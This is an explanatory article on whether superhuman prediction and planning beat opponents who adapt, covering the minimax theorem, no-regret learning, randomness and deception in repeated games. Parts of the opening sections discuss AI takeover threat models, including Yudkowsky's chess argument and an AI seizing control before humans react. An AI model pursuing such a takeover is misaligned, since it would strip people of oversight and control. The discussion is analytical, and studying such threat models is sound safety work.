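# Limits of superhuman prediction and planning against opponents who adapt

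## What does it mean to predict or plan better than an opponent?

Superhuman prediction and planning are the abilities to foresee events, or to work out a course of action, better than any person can. Chess programs have outplanned the best human players for about two decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much such abilities would help a system outside board games, where opponents can change their behaviour, acquire the same tools or retaliate. Some expect a sufficiently capable system to overcome any human opposition, while others expect the gains to shrink quickly because the world is noisy and rivals adapt. The dispute draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, and on evidence from games, markets, computer security and the history of arms races.

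Predicting or planning better than an opponent can involve three abilities that are often treated as one. Predicting the world means estimating what will happen among things that don't react to the forecast, such as storms. Predicting an opponent means estimating the choice of someone who has a reason to make the estimate wrong. If a goalkeeper always dives to each striker's favourite side, strikers will soon start shooting to the other. Planning means searching through sequences of moves and replies. A chess program considers a move, the possible replies, and its own answers to those replies. It scores the positions at the end of each line, then works backwards to find the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible.

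A player can be good at planning but bad at predicting an opponent, or the reverse. In *Spies of the Mind*, the game designer David Sirlin treats reading the opponent as a separate skill, which he calls *yomi*, a Japanese term. He points out that the hard decisions in game theory disappear for anyone who knows what the other player will do next. A typical chess engine has almost no *yomi*, but it still beats people with a search that assumes the opponent will make the best reply at every turn.

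### The vocabulary of contests

A payoff is what a player receives once everyone has acted, such as one point for a win at chess, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is the standard example, and Chassy and Gobet, who used it to study risk-taking, describe it as zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the sides can gain or lose together, as when a union and an employer either settle a wage dispute or end up in a strike that hurts them both.

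A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player might choose each shape with probability one third. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the value is zero, because choosing each shape with probability one third averages zero against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy.

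Equilibrium play, such as choosing rock, paper and scissors at random a third of the time each, guarantees at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Exploitative play targets a particular opponent's mistakes and may create weaknesses of its own. Suppose an opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round, while equilibrium play still averages zero. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper-thrower loses a point every round. In a game like this, predicting people well helps only through exploitative play, so the advantage lasts only as long as the opponent keeps making the mistake.

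### Measuring an edge

Chess also supplies a scale for the size of an advantage. The Elo rating, named after the physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and 200 points gives 0.76. For a lead of 400, the term 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91. Robertie (2013), in *Luck in Chess*, puts the same gap in words: the stronger player wins "90-odd percent" of the time and the other player wins a few. (A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 0.91 over a hundred games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.)

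The expected score given by the formula levels off as the rating lead grows. Increasing a lead from 400 to 800 points raises the expected score from 0.91 to 0.99. That is a large gain in playing strength, but it adds only 0.08 of a point per game, because nobody can score more than 1. A player's advantage in skill can therefore keep growing with almost no further improvement in results. Ratings also compare players only within the pool that produced them, so an 800-point lead at chess doesn't show how well its holder would play poker, let alone run a war.

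### The argument from chess

A novice playing a strong chess engine can predict that they will lose, even though they cannot predict the engine's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, generalized from this that people who face a system far more capable than they are should expect to lose without knowing how.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation where he worked, Yudkowsky attributed half of the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. This half is the claim that to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move, you would have to play at its level. On the strong version of Vinge's view, the future after smarter-than-human minds arrive is therefore absolutely unpredictable. Vinge had run into the problem when he proposed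 a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell turned it down, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

Yudkowsky accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. Of the sources cited here, the earliest to contain his full argument is the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a draft of which is dated August 2006. In it, he argues that a weaker player cannot predict exactly where a stronger one will move, but can predict who will win. He then explained why both can be true in two blog posts from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*.

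*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, shows that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The programmers of a superhuman chess player therefore cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Yampolskiy (2019) turned this argument into a formal result that it is impossible to precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

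In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky's own chess is too weak to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better is about how the game will end. He assigns more probability to the enormous class of final positions that are wins for Kasparov, and a loss or a draw would be evidence against his belief. He compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is still confident of arriving, provided that the driver wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

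In a thought experiment from the LessWrong wiki entry *Vingean uncertainty*, a person assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person's forecasts of each move are the same for both players, yet the person should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move the person thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, it probably has a strength the person missed.

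An opponent's unpredictability, then, is not in itself a reason to expect to lose. A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises* made the same observation about an opponent who moves at random. Nobody can guess that opponent's next move, and every surprise makes beating them look more certain. A player expects to lose because they know the opponent chooses moves in order to win and is good at it.

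The argument could fail if any of three conditions is not met. The stronger party must want something incompatible with what the weaker party wants, it must be competent in the domain where they compete, and the game must leave room for skill. *Vingean uncertainty* says the reasoning can break down in a very simple, closed domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a competent one. The same entry notes that a novice who cannot imagine what moves a chess program will make still knows that it will not knock over the board.

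That last example can support either side. A sceptic can take it to show that superiority in one domain doesn't carry over to others. Someone who expects AI to win can point out that much of the novice's comfort comes from the game being confined to the board, and the real world has no such limit. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revive the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reply that long-range planning helps far less in a noisy world than it does on a board.

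### Capability as prediction

Extending the argument beyond chess requires a notion of capability that applies in other domains. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala proposes prediction. He starts from the work of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent acts in steps and receives an observation and a reward after each action. The more reward it collects across a very broad weighted collection of possible environments, the more intelligent it is. To do well, it has to learn from as few observations as possible which actions will bring the most reward. Sotala therefore treats the question of how capable AI can become as a question of how much better than humans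 it can get at predicting, from small amounts of data, which actions further its goals.

He takes seriously the objection that prediction has hard limits, since errors accumulate and looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurement and computation. But he replies that humans are not necessarily near those limits. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which the best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted world events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did at 100 days. If some people can do that much better than others with ordinary research and careful thought, the typical human forecaster was not close to the limit.

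This is decent evidence about predicting the world, but much weaker evidence about predicting an opponent. The contest included questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union by a certain date, and no Greek minister was choosing policy to make the forecasts wrong. Legg and Hutter's environments can include other agents, but a score averaged over all the environments does not show how an agent would fare against a particular rival who had spent a year studying it. Sotala does report, however, that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein class poker and warfare as uncertain domains that still reward skill, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it.

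### Three questions about an advantage

Suppose one side predicts or plans much better than the other. How large is its advantage in a single contest, with both sides as they are now? How long does the advantage last once opponents respond? Can that side use it to gain permanent power before it fades?

A planner can be better than an opponent in one sense but not in another. A grandmaster who finds a strong new move in a popular opening may win the next game with it, but rivals will study the published game and have an answer ready by the next tournament. Conspirators who outplan a government for one night may control the army and the television station by morning, and never need to outplan anybody again. A company might forecast demand better than its competitors for thirty years and earn good profits without gaining any power over them.

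The second question depends on what opponents are able to do. They have roughly five kinds of response:

- Randomising. A side that picks its actions by a mixed strategy leaves less for a predictor of its choices to exploit.
- Learning. The losing side studies its defeats and stops repeating the mistakes that caused them.
- Copying. Rivals build, buy or steal the capability that beat them.
- Hardening. A defender patches the software, guards the gate or spreads out the targets, so that a correct prediction is worth less to the attacker.
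- Retaliating. The losing side imposes costs elsewhere, by sanctions or by force, so that winning the original contest no longer pays.

Hardly any of these responses help a novice playing chess against an engine. Randomising gains nothing, since the engine sees each move before it replies. A single game is too short to learn much from. Copying would mean consulting a second engine, which the rules forbid. The rules also give both sides the same pieces whatever the threat, so the novice has nothing to harden, and the novice could retaliate only by breaking them. Chess is therefore close to the worst possible setting for the weaker side, and a forecast that the weaker side will lose needs more support where these responses are available. Most of them take time, however, and Sotala considers the possibility that an AI becomes able to take control of the world before any human can react.

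## Can a weaker player hold off an opponent who predicts better?

Choosing at random protects a rock-paper-scissors player even from an opponent who predicts people perfectly. The same defence works in matching pennies, a simpler game in which two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other, the hider, if the coins match and loses a point to the hider if they differ.

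Suppose the hider tosses a fair coin each round and plays whatever comes up, and the matcher knows this. If the matcher plays heads, the coins match half the time, so the matcher's average payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Tails also averages zero, and so does any way of switching between the two. Even complete knowledge of the hider's habits wouldn't raise the matcher's average, because those habits don't affect the toss.

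A matcher can exploit a hider who favors one side of the coin, but a small bias yields only a small gain. Against a hider who plays heads 60% of the time, a matcher who always plays heads gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round on average. If the hider plays heads 51% of the time, with no other pattern, even the best predictor can average a gain of only 0.02 points a round.

### The minimax theorem

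In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that something similar holds in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. Write M(p, q) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses the mixed strategy p and the second uses q. The minimax theorem, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) calls a fundamental result of game theory, is that

max over p of min over q of M(p, q) = min over q of max over p of M(p, q) = v,

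where v is the value of the game. On the left, the first player announces a mixed strategy and the second player picks the best reply to it. In the middle, the second player has to announce first. The two sides are equal, so a player who mixes correctly loses nothing by telling the opponent the probabilities in advance. Without mixing this would be false. In matching pennies, a player who has to announce "heads" or "tails" loses a point every round.

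The right mixture depends on the payoffs. In a version of matching pennies where the matcher wins 3 points when both coins show heads and the other payoffs stay at 1 point, a matcher who always plays heads against a fair coin averages 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point a round. The hider does better by playing heads with probability 1/3. Playing heads then earns the matcher an average of 3 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 1/3, and playing tails earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The value of this game to the matcher is therefore 1/3 of a point a round, and a hider who plays this mixture loses that much on average even to a superhuman predictor.

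### Learning without solving the game

To use this protection, the weaker player has to know the right mixture. In a small game, a computer can find it quickly. In a large one, the weaker player may be unable to calculate it, or may not know the payoffs well enough to try. If the same contest is repeated many times, the weaker player can get most of the protection another way.

The method relies on regret, which is how much worse a player did over many rounds than the best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have done. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, is a simple example. With N actions, and payoffs between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

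1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action at random. The probability of each action is its weight divided by the total of all the weights.
3. After the round, work out what every action would have earned against the opponent's actual move.
4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(η × payoff), where η is a small positive number, and return to step 2.

If the player knows that there will be T rounds and sets η to √(8 ln N / T), then

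expected regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2).

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Its proof is short. The total weight starts at N. It must end at or above e^(ηG), where G is the total payoff of the best single action, because that action's own weight is part of the total. But the total weight can grow quickly only if the learner is doing well, since the actions with large weights are the ones the learner is likely to play. If the learner's expected total payoff is L, the final total is at most N × e^(ηL + η²T/8). Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives

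G − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of taking time to find the good actions, and the second is the cost of overreacting to luck. The chosen η makes them equal. (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, goes through the argument line by line with losses instead of payoffs, and with a slightly looser constant.)

With 2 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(10,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 59 points in total and 0.006 per round. With 1,000,000 actions and 100 rounds, the total is lower, at about 26 points, but the bound per round is higher, at 0.26.

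Low regret protects the learner because the opponent's moves over a whole contest form a mixture of actions. By the minimax theorem, at least one of the learner's actions earns at least the value of the game against that mixture. A learner with low regret does almost as well as its best single action, so it earns almost the value of the game or more. Freund and Schapire proved this for an arbitrary opponent in 1999, and *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) points out that their result also gives a new proof of the minimax theorem.

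In ordinary matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the learner can expect to win at least 4,941 rounds out of 10,000 against any opponent. Tossing a fair coin would win 5,000 on average, so the learner may average up to 59 fewer wins because it hasn't worked out the equilibrium. But it can take advantage of a careless opponent. Against a hider who plays heads 60% of the time, a matcher using the algorithm expects at least 5,941 wins, while a matcher tossing a coin still expects 5,000.

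### Long simple contests and short complex ones

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions, so having many actions is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Going from two actions to a million increases the rounds needed for the same regret per round only about twentyfold, from about 10,000 to about 200,000. But many important contests happen only once or a few times. They also offer a great many actions, since a plan with just twenty yes-or-no decisions has over a million versions.

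*The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses spam filtering as an example of an adversarial problem, because spammers deliberately change their messages to get past the filter. This contest is long, so a filter that loses a little to each new trick can recover over millions of later messages, whereas a government facing its first coup attempt has no such opportunity. For a single round with two actions, the bound is 0.59, which is useless as a guarantee because a coin toss already guarantees half a point in matching pennies.

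A better algorithm wouldn't help much. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case. This is because regret is measured against the action that did best in hindsight, which is hard to match when there are many actions. Suppose a million actions each pay 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. Over 100 rounds every player expects 50 points, but the luckiest action will earn about 74. A player can therefore have a large regret without having been outwitted. But in a short contest with many actions, the learner cannot tell good actions from lucky ones, and an opponent who already understands the game can take advantage of that.

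Both kinds of protection depend on keeping the current random draw secret. They hold even if the opponent knows the algorithm, the weights and the exact probabilities for the next round. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) repeats the standard statement of the method, in which those probabilities depend only on earlier rounds and the learner sees the new losses only after setting them. But an opponent who sees the draw before moving can win all 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. At least one of "always heads" and "always tails" would have won 5,000 or more rounds against those same moves, so the learner's regret is at least 5,000 instead of 59.

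Regret is also limited because it measures how another action would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. A real opponent might have responded to that action differently. In a zero-sum game, the learner still gets nearly the value of the game, but in a general-sum game, an opponent can sometimes profit by steering the learner.

### How well do people randomise?

People are bad at making random choices without a coin or a computer. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Wang, Xu and Zhou divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with new random pairings within the group every round, and the students earned cash in proportion to their scores. The payoff for a win varied between groups, from 1.1 to 100 times the payoff for a tie.

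Judged only by how often they chose each action, the students played almost perfectly. Excluding one group whose members hardly ever changed their action, they chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. An opponent who knew only these averages could gain about 0.04 points a round by always playing paper, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1.

The students' weakness was the order of their choices. Those who had just won tended to repeat the winning action. When a win paid at least twice as much as a tie, those who had just lost were most likely to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last move. For example, a student whose rock lost to paper tended to play scissors next. As a result, groups drifted from playing slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. A full cycle took between 30 and 60 rounds on average. The drift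 was slightly faster in the second half of the session, so practice hadn't removed it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much a good predictor would have won against the students, because they never played one. The students also had little reason to hide their habits, since they kept changing opponents. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, describes a gap in what is known about how these response habits change with learning. People who were losing money to a machine every round might learn to break their habits or just replace them with new ones.

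People also have limited ability to spot patterns in others' play. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven computer opponents. Each opponent followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, so a player who worked it out could win about nine rounds in ten. When the pattern depended only on the previous move, people won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds. When it depended on whether the computer had won, lost or tied the last round, they won about 40%. Against the most complicated pattern they won 34.1%, no better than guessing.

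The researchers then gave the same task to an agent that used the language model GPT-4o to propose and test theories about its opponent. By itself, it did about as well as people against most of the opponents. When given a plain description of each opponent's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven, so the hard part was thinking of the right theory. A system that can consider many more theories than a person may therefore find habits that a human opponent would miss, and people who feel safe because other people can't predict them may be wrong.

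### Can a computer supply the randomness?

One remedy is to let a machine choose, but most computer "randomness" comes from a fixed formula that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, which creates a different weakness.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that a player needs n fair coin tosses to play n rounds of matching pennies perfectly. If the player has only (1 − γ)n tosses, an opponent can make them lose at least γ points a round on average. With 9,000 tosses for 10,000 rounds, for example, the average loss is at least 0.1 points a round.

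The predictor lists every sequence of moves that the opponent's coin tosses could produce. In each round, it guesses the move that most of the remaining sequences have for that round, then crosses out the sequences that don't match the actual move. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half the list. If the opponent generates 10,000 rounds of moves from a 128-bit seed, the predictor can be wrong at most 128 times.

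But that list would start with about 3 × 10^38 sequences, far too many for any computer to go through, so the opponent would need a shortcut. Cryptographers build their generators from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one-way functions exist, a short seed can produce a long sequence that no efficient program can predict noticeably better than by guessing, so pseudo-random play is good enough against any opponent with limited computing power. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

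*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) covers repeated two-player zero-sum games in which neither side has a single action that is always at least as good as the rest. It shows that if one-way functions do not exist and one player's supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds, an efficient opponent can earn more than the value of any such game. The opponent learns enough about the player's hidden seed from the moves so far to predict the next one. The guaranteed gain is small because the proof needs only one successful prediction. The paper leaves open whether an efficient opponent could win a fixed amount every round, and it describes the existence of one-way functions as the major open problem of cryptography.

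A superhuman predictor would therefore have to be a superhuman codebreaker to beat a well-made random number generator. Even superhuman codebreaking would not help against physical randomness, such as electrical noise or dice. Ten thousand rounds of matching pennies take 10,000 random bits, or 1,250 bytes, less than a page of text. The weaker side is much more likely to lose because someone leaked the random draws, or ignored them on a hunch, than because it ran out of random numbers.

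### Winning a match while losing every game

Adapting can also help a player who is weaker in every game, if the match result is what counts. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) gives the example of a two-game chess match in which the weaker player can either attack or defend, while her opponent always plays the same way. If she attacks, she wins with probability 0.45 and loses with probability 0.55. If she defends, she wins with probability 0.10, draws with probability 0.75 and loses with probability 0.15. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, her expected score per game is −0.10 when she attacks and −0.05 when she defends.

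Any plan that she fixes in advance gives her a negative expected result for the match. But suppose she attacks in the first game, then defends if she won it and attacks again if she lost. There are five possible outcomes:

| First game | Second game | Probability | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.0450 | Won |
| Win | Draw | 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.3375 | Won |
| Win | Loss | 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.0675 | Tied |
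| Loss | Win | 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 | Tied |
| Loss | Loss | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 | Lost |

She wins the match with probability 0.3825 and loses it with probability 0.3025, so her expected match result is +0.08. But her expected total score over the two games is −0.10 − 0.45 × 0.05 − 0.55 × 0.10 = −0.1775. She expects −0.10 from the first game, and from the second she expects −0.05 if she won the first and −0.10 if she lost it. No style gives her a positive expected score in any game, so no combination of styles can make the total positive. Adapting changes how her losses are distributed, so that most of her match wins are by a single game and all her match losses are by two.

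The trick works only in short matches. Anselmi and Gaujal prove that if both styles lose on average, the weaker player's chance of losing the match approaches certainty as the number of games grows, however well she adapts. When the styles are nearly even, a short match can still last dozens of games. In one of their examples, her best match length is 32 games, with an expected result of about +0.45. The trick also depends on the stronger player keeping a fixed style, and a real opponent who had fallen behind would probably start taking more risks.

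A long match can favour the weaker player if she has a defence that always draws. She can then attack until she is one game ahead and draw the remaining games. With the attacking odds above, she eventually gets ahead with probability 0.45/0.55, so she wins a sufficiently long match about 82% of the time. Here, being able to protect a lead helps her more than a considerable improvement in her play would.

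### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee of the value of the game helps a player little if that value is very low. If a town has ten gates and one guard, and an attacker can get in through any unguarded gate, the town can do no better than post the guard at a random gate each night, which stops one attack in ten. Better prediction can't raise the attacker's success rate above 90%, but that rate is already high. To lower it, the town needs more guards or fewer gates.

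The learning guarantee also assumes that the player finds out after each round what every action would have earned. Often people learn only the result of what they did. A doctor sees how a patient responds to one treatment, but not how the same patient would have responded to the others. EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for this situation, estimates the missing payoffs from the ones it observes, but its regret bound is much weaker, at √(2TN ln N). For 2 actions and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 167 points, or 0.017 a round, which is still useful. For a million actions and 100 rounds it is over 50,000 points, which guarantees nothing because nobody can score more than 100.

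The minimax theorem and the regret bounds apply only to the actions on the list. A town that perfectly randomises which gate it guards has no protection against a tunnel it never thought of, and low regret would mean only that it had chosen well among the gates. Someone who expects a highly capable AI to win can reasonably say that its advantage would lie in finding moves its opponents had not considered.

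Even a complete list of moves and payoffs may not be enough for a weaker player to hold off a stronger one. The rules of chess specify every legal move and payoff, so the game has a definite result under perfect play, which most experts believe is a draw. There is therefore probably a strategy with which a novice would never lose to the best engine in the world. But the novice has no way of finding it, and would learn very little about it from losing a forty-move game to the engine.

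## Does the better predictor gain when both sides can win or lose together?

The guarantees that protect a weaker player in zero-sum games are much less useful in trade, bargaining or threats. A player in a general-sum game can still guarantee itself some minimum, but that minimum is often far below what the two sides could earn together. Each side's choices also depend on what it expects from the other. A player with better foresight can profit by shaping those expectations but can also lose because of them.

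### Profiting from commitment

Suppose a supplier can ship either cheap or good parts, and a customer can place either a small or a large order. The first number in each cell is the supplier's payoff and the second is the customer's.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap parts | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Good parts | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The supplier earns one point more by shipping cheap parts, whatever the customer orders. A customer who realises this places a small order, so the supplier gets 2 and the customer gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

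If the supplier can commit to shipping good parts, perhaps through a contract with heavy penalties, the customer will place a large order and the supplier will get 3. The supplier does even better by committing to a mixture. If it commits to shipping good parts 51% of the time, a large order still earns the customer slightly more than a small one (0.51 against 0.49), and the supplier averages 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 4 = 3.49. The customer averages 0.51, about half of what it got when the supplier couldn't commit.

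A player's commitment payoff, which economists call the Stackelberg value, is the highest average payoff it can get by committing to a mixed strategy when the other side gives its best reply. For the supplier it is 3.5.

A far-sighted player doesn't need the contract against a no-regret learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the player can get as close as it likes to its commitment payoff in a long enough game by playing a suitable mixture until the learner adjusts. Suppose the supplier ships good parts at random 60% of the time for 10,000 rounds and tells the customer nothing. The customer then loses 0.2 points on average with each small order. If it uses the multiplicative-weights algorithm, its expected regret is at most 59 points, so it will place fewer than 300 small orders on average. This regret guarantee protects the customer,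 but it also makes the customer easy to steer, and the supplier can expect at least 3.34 points a round.

The proof assumes that there is only one learner and that none of its actions is always matched or beaten by another action or a mixture of actions. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the far-sighted player averages less than its commitment payoff. The two learners' choices can become correlated, and the player can then guarantee only a payoff that allows for that correlation.

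### Deceiving a learner

The supplier might be less honest and ship good parts only until the customer trusts it, then switch to cheap ones. If it switches halfway through 10,000 rounds, large orders are by then 5,000 points ahead of small ones in the customer's records, and cheap parts take another 5,000 rounds to erase that lead. The supplier gets 3 points a round in the first half and 4 in the second, for an average of 3.5.

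That is its commitment payoff, so the deception has gained it nothing over an honest announcement. Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-regret learner with only two actions, no plan can beat the commitment payoff by more than an amount per round that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. The same limit applies in every zero-sum game.

A third action can remove the limit. The next table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues. The far-sighted player (the planner) chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the planner's payoff is listed first.

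| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the planner loses 2 points a round. At exactly half, the learner is willing to play Right, and the planner averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. No other commitment does better, so the planner's commitment payoff is zero.

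Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the best total record so far, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The planner can proceed as follows:

1. In rounds 1 to 5,000, play Top. Left has the best record, so the learner plays Left and the planner gets nothing. Left's record rises to 500 and Mid's falls to −5,000, while Right's stays at 0.
2. In rounds 5,001 to 5,500, play Bottom. The learner stays with Left until its record has dropped back to 0, and the planner still gets nothing.
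3. In rounds 5,501 to 10,000, keep playing Bottom. Mid now earns the learner a point a round, but its record is still recovering from the first half. Right has the best record, so the learner plays Right and the planner gets 2 points a round.

The planner finishes with 9,000 points, or 0.9 a round instead of zero. The learner gains 500 points, then loses them and finishes with 0. No single action would have earned it more than 0 over the whole game, so it has no regret. But it could have earned 5,000 points in the second half by playing Mid every round.

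Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are vulnerable to this trick because they favour whichever action has earned the most overall. They take longer to settle on an action, so the planner earns somewhat less. A learner can defend itself by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. In this example, replacing Right with Mid every time would have gained the learner 4,500 points. Some algorithms have an average swap regret that shrinks towards zero, and Deng and colleagues prove that a planner facing one of them can't get more than its commitment payoff in the long run.

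### How much does deception gain, and how hard is it to plan?

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) measure how much a player can gain by behaving one way for a while and then switching. They compare this to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. Their "deception bonus" is the payoff from the best sequence of moves minus the payoff from the best fixed mixture of moves the player could have announced in advance. Randomising is not deceptive under this definition, because a player can announce its probabilities and stick to them.

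Most of their results concern a learner that never randomizes and always plays whichever action would have done best against all the opponent's past moves. In one of their games, which resembles matching pennies, this learner is the matcher and can also sit out a round for a tiny payoff. The planner alternates between heads and tails. Whenever the planner has shown one side more often, the learner shows that side and the planner shows the other. When the counts are equal, the learner sits out. The planner wins about 5,000 points in 10,000 rounds, while the best announced mixture would have won none.

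To find the typical bonus, Ahmadi and colleagues ran 500 trials for each setting, using games with random payoffs. The average bonus was consistently low in general-sum games and substantially larger in zero-sum ones. They suggest that a random general-sum game often contains an outcome that suits both players, so there is less to gain from deceit. The zero-sum result is consistent with the limit that Deng and colleagues proved, because that limit applies only to no-regret learners, and a learner that never randomises isn't one.

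Finding the best deception can be extremely hard. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that planning against this simple learner is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games and even if the planner aims for only a fixed fraction, however small, of the best possible payoff. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for NP-hard problems, and most believe none exists.

One of their examples illustrates the difficulty. The planner has four preparatory actions and a fifth that brings a large prize, but only if the learner has first gone to the right column. The learner goes there only when the effects of the four preparatory actions cancel out exactly. Because those effects are multiples of 11, 13, 17 and 19, the planner needs at least 12,901 rounds to collect the prize. A planner that looked only a few hundred moves ahead would not find it.

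Potential victims can take only limited comfort from this result, because it concerns the hardest games. The learner responds only to how often the planner has used each action, so in a small game a computer can check every combination of counts. With three actions and 100 rounds there are fewer than 200,000 combinations, but with 20 actions there are about 3 × 10^22. A planner may also gain a good deal without knowing whether a better plan exists.

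### Policy regret

Regret takes the opponent's moves as given, so it can be badly misleading in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over 100 rounds, they cooperate throughout and earn 300 points each. Against the same 100 cooperative moves, always defecting would have earned 400, so each player has a regret of 100. But a player who always defected would have made the opponent defect from the second round on, and earned only 4 + 99 = 103.

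Policy regret corrects for this. It is how much more a player would have earned if they had followed the best alternative plan from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. The best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301 points. Each player's policy regret is therefore 1 instead of 100.

Earlier researchers who applied policy regret to games compared the player only with someone who repeats a single action, and they assumed that the opponent's strategy hardly depends on recent moves. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) drop both restrictions in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. They let the plan the player is compared with respond to the opponent and change over time. They prove that nobody can keep this kind of regret low without some limits on how much that plan varies and how strongly both sides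 react to the distant past, and they give learning algorithms that work under such limits. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by trusting each other, players who used the new measure reached more cooperative results.

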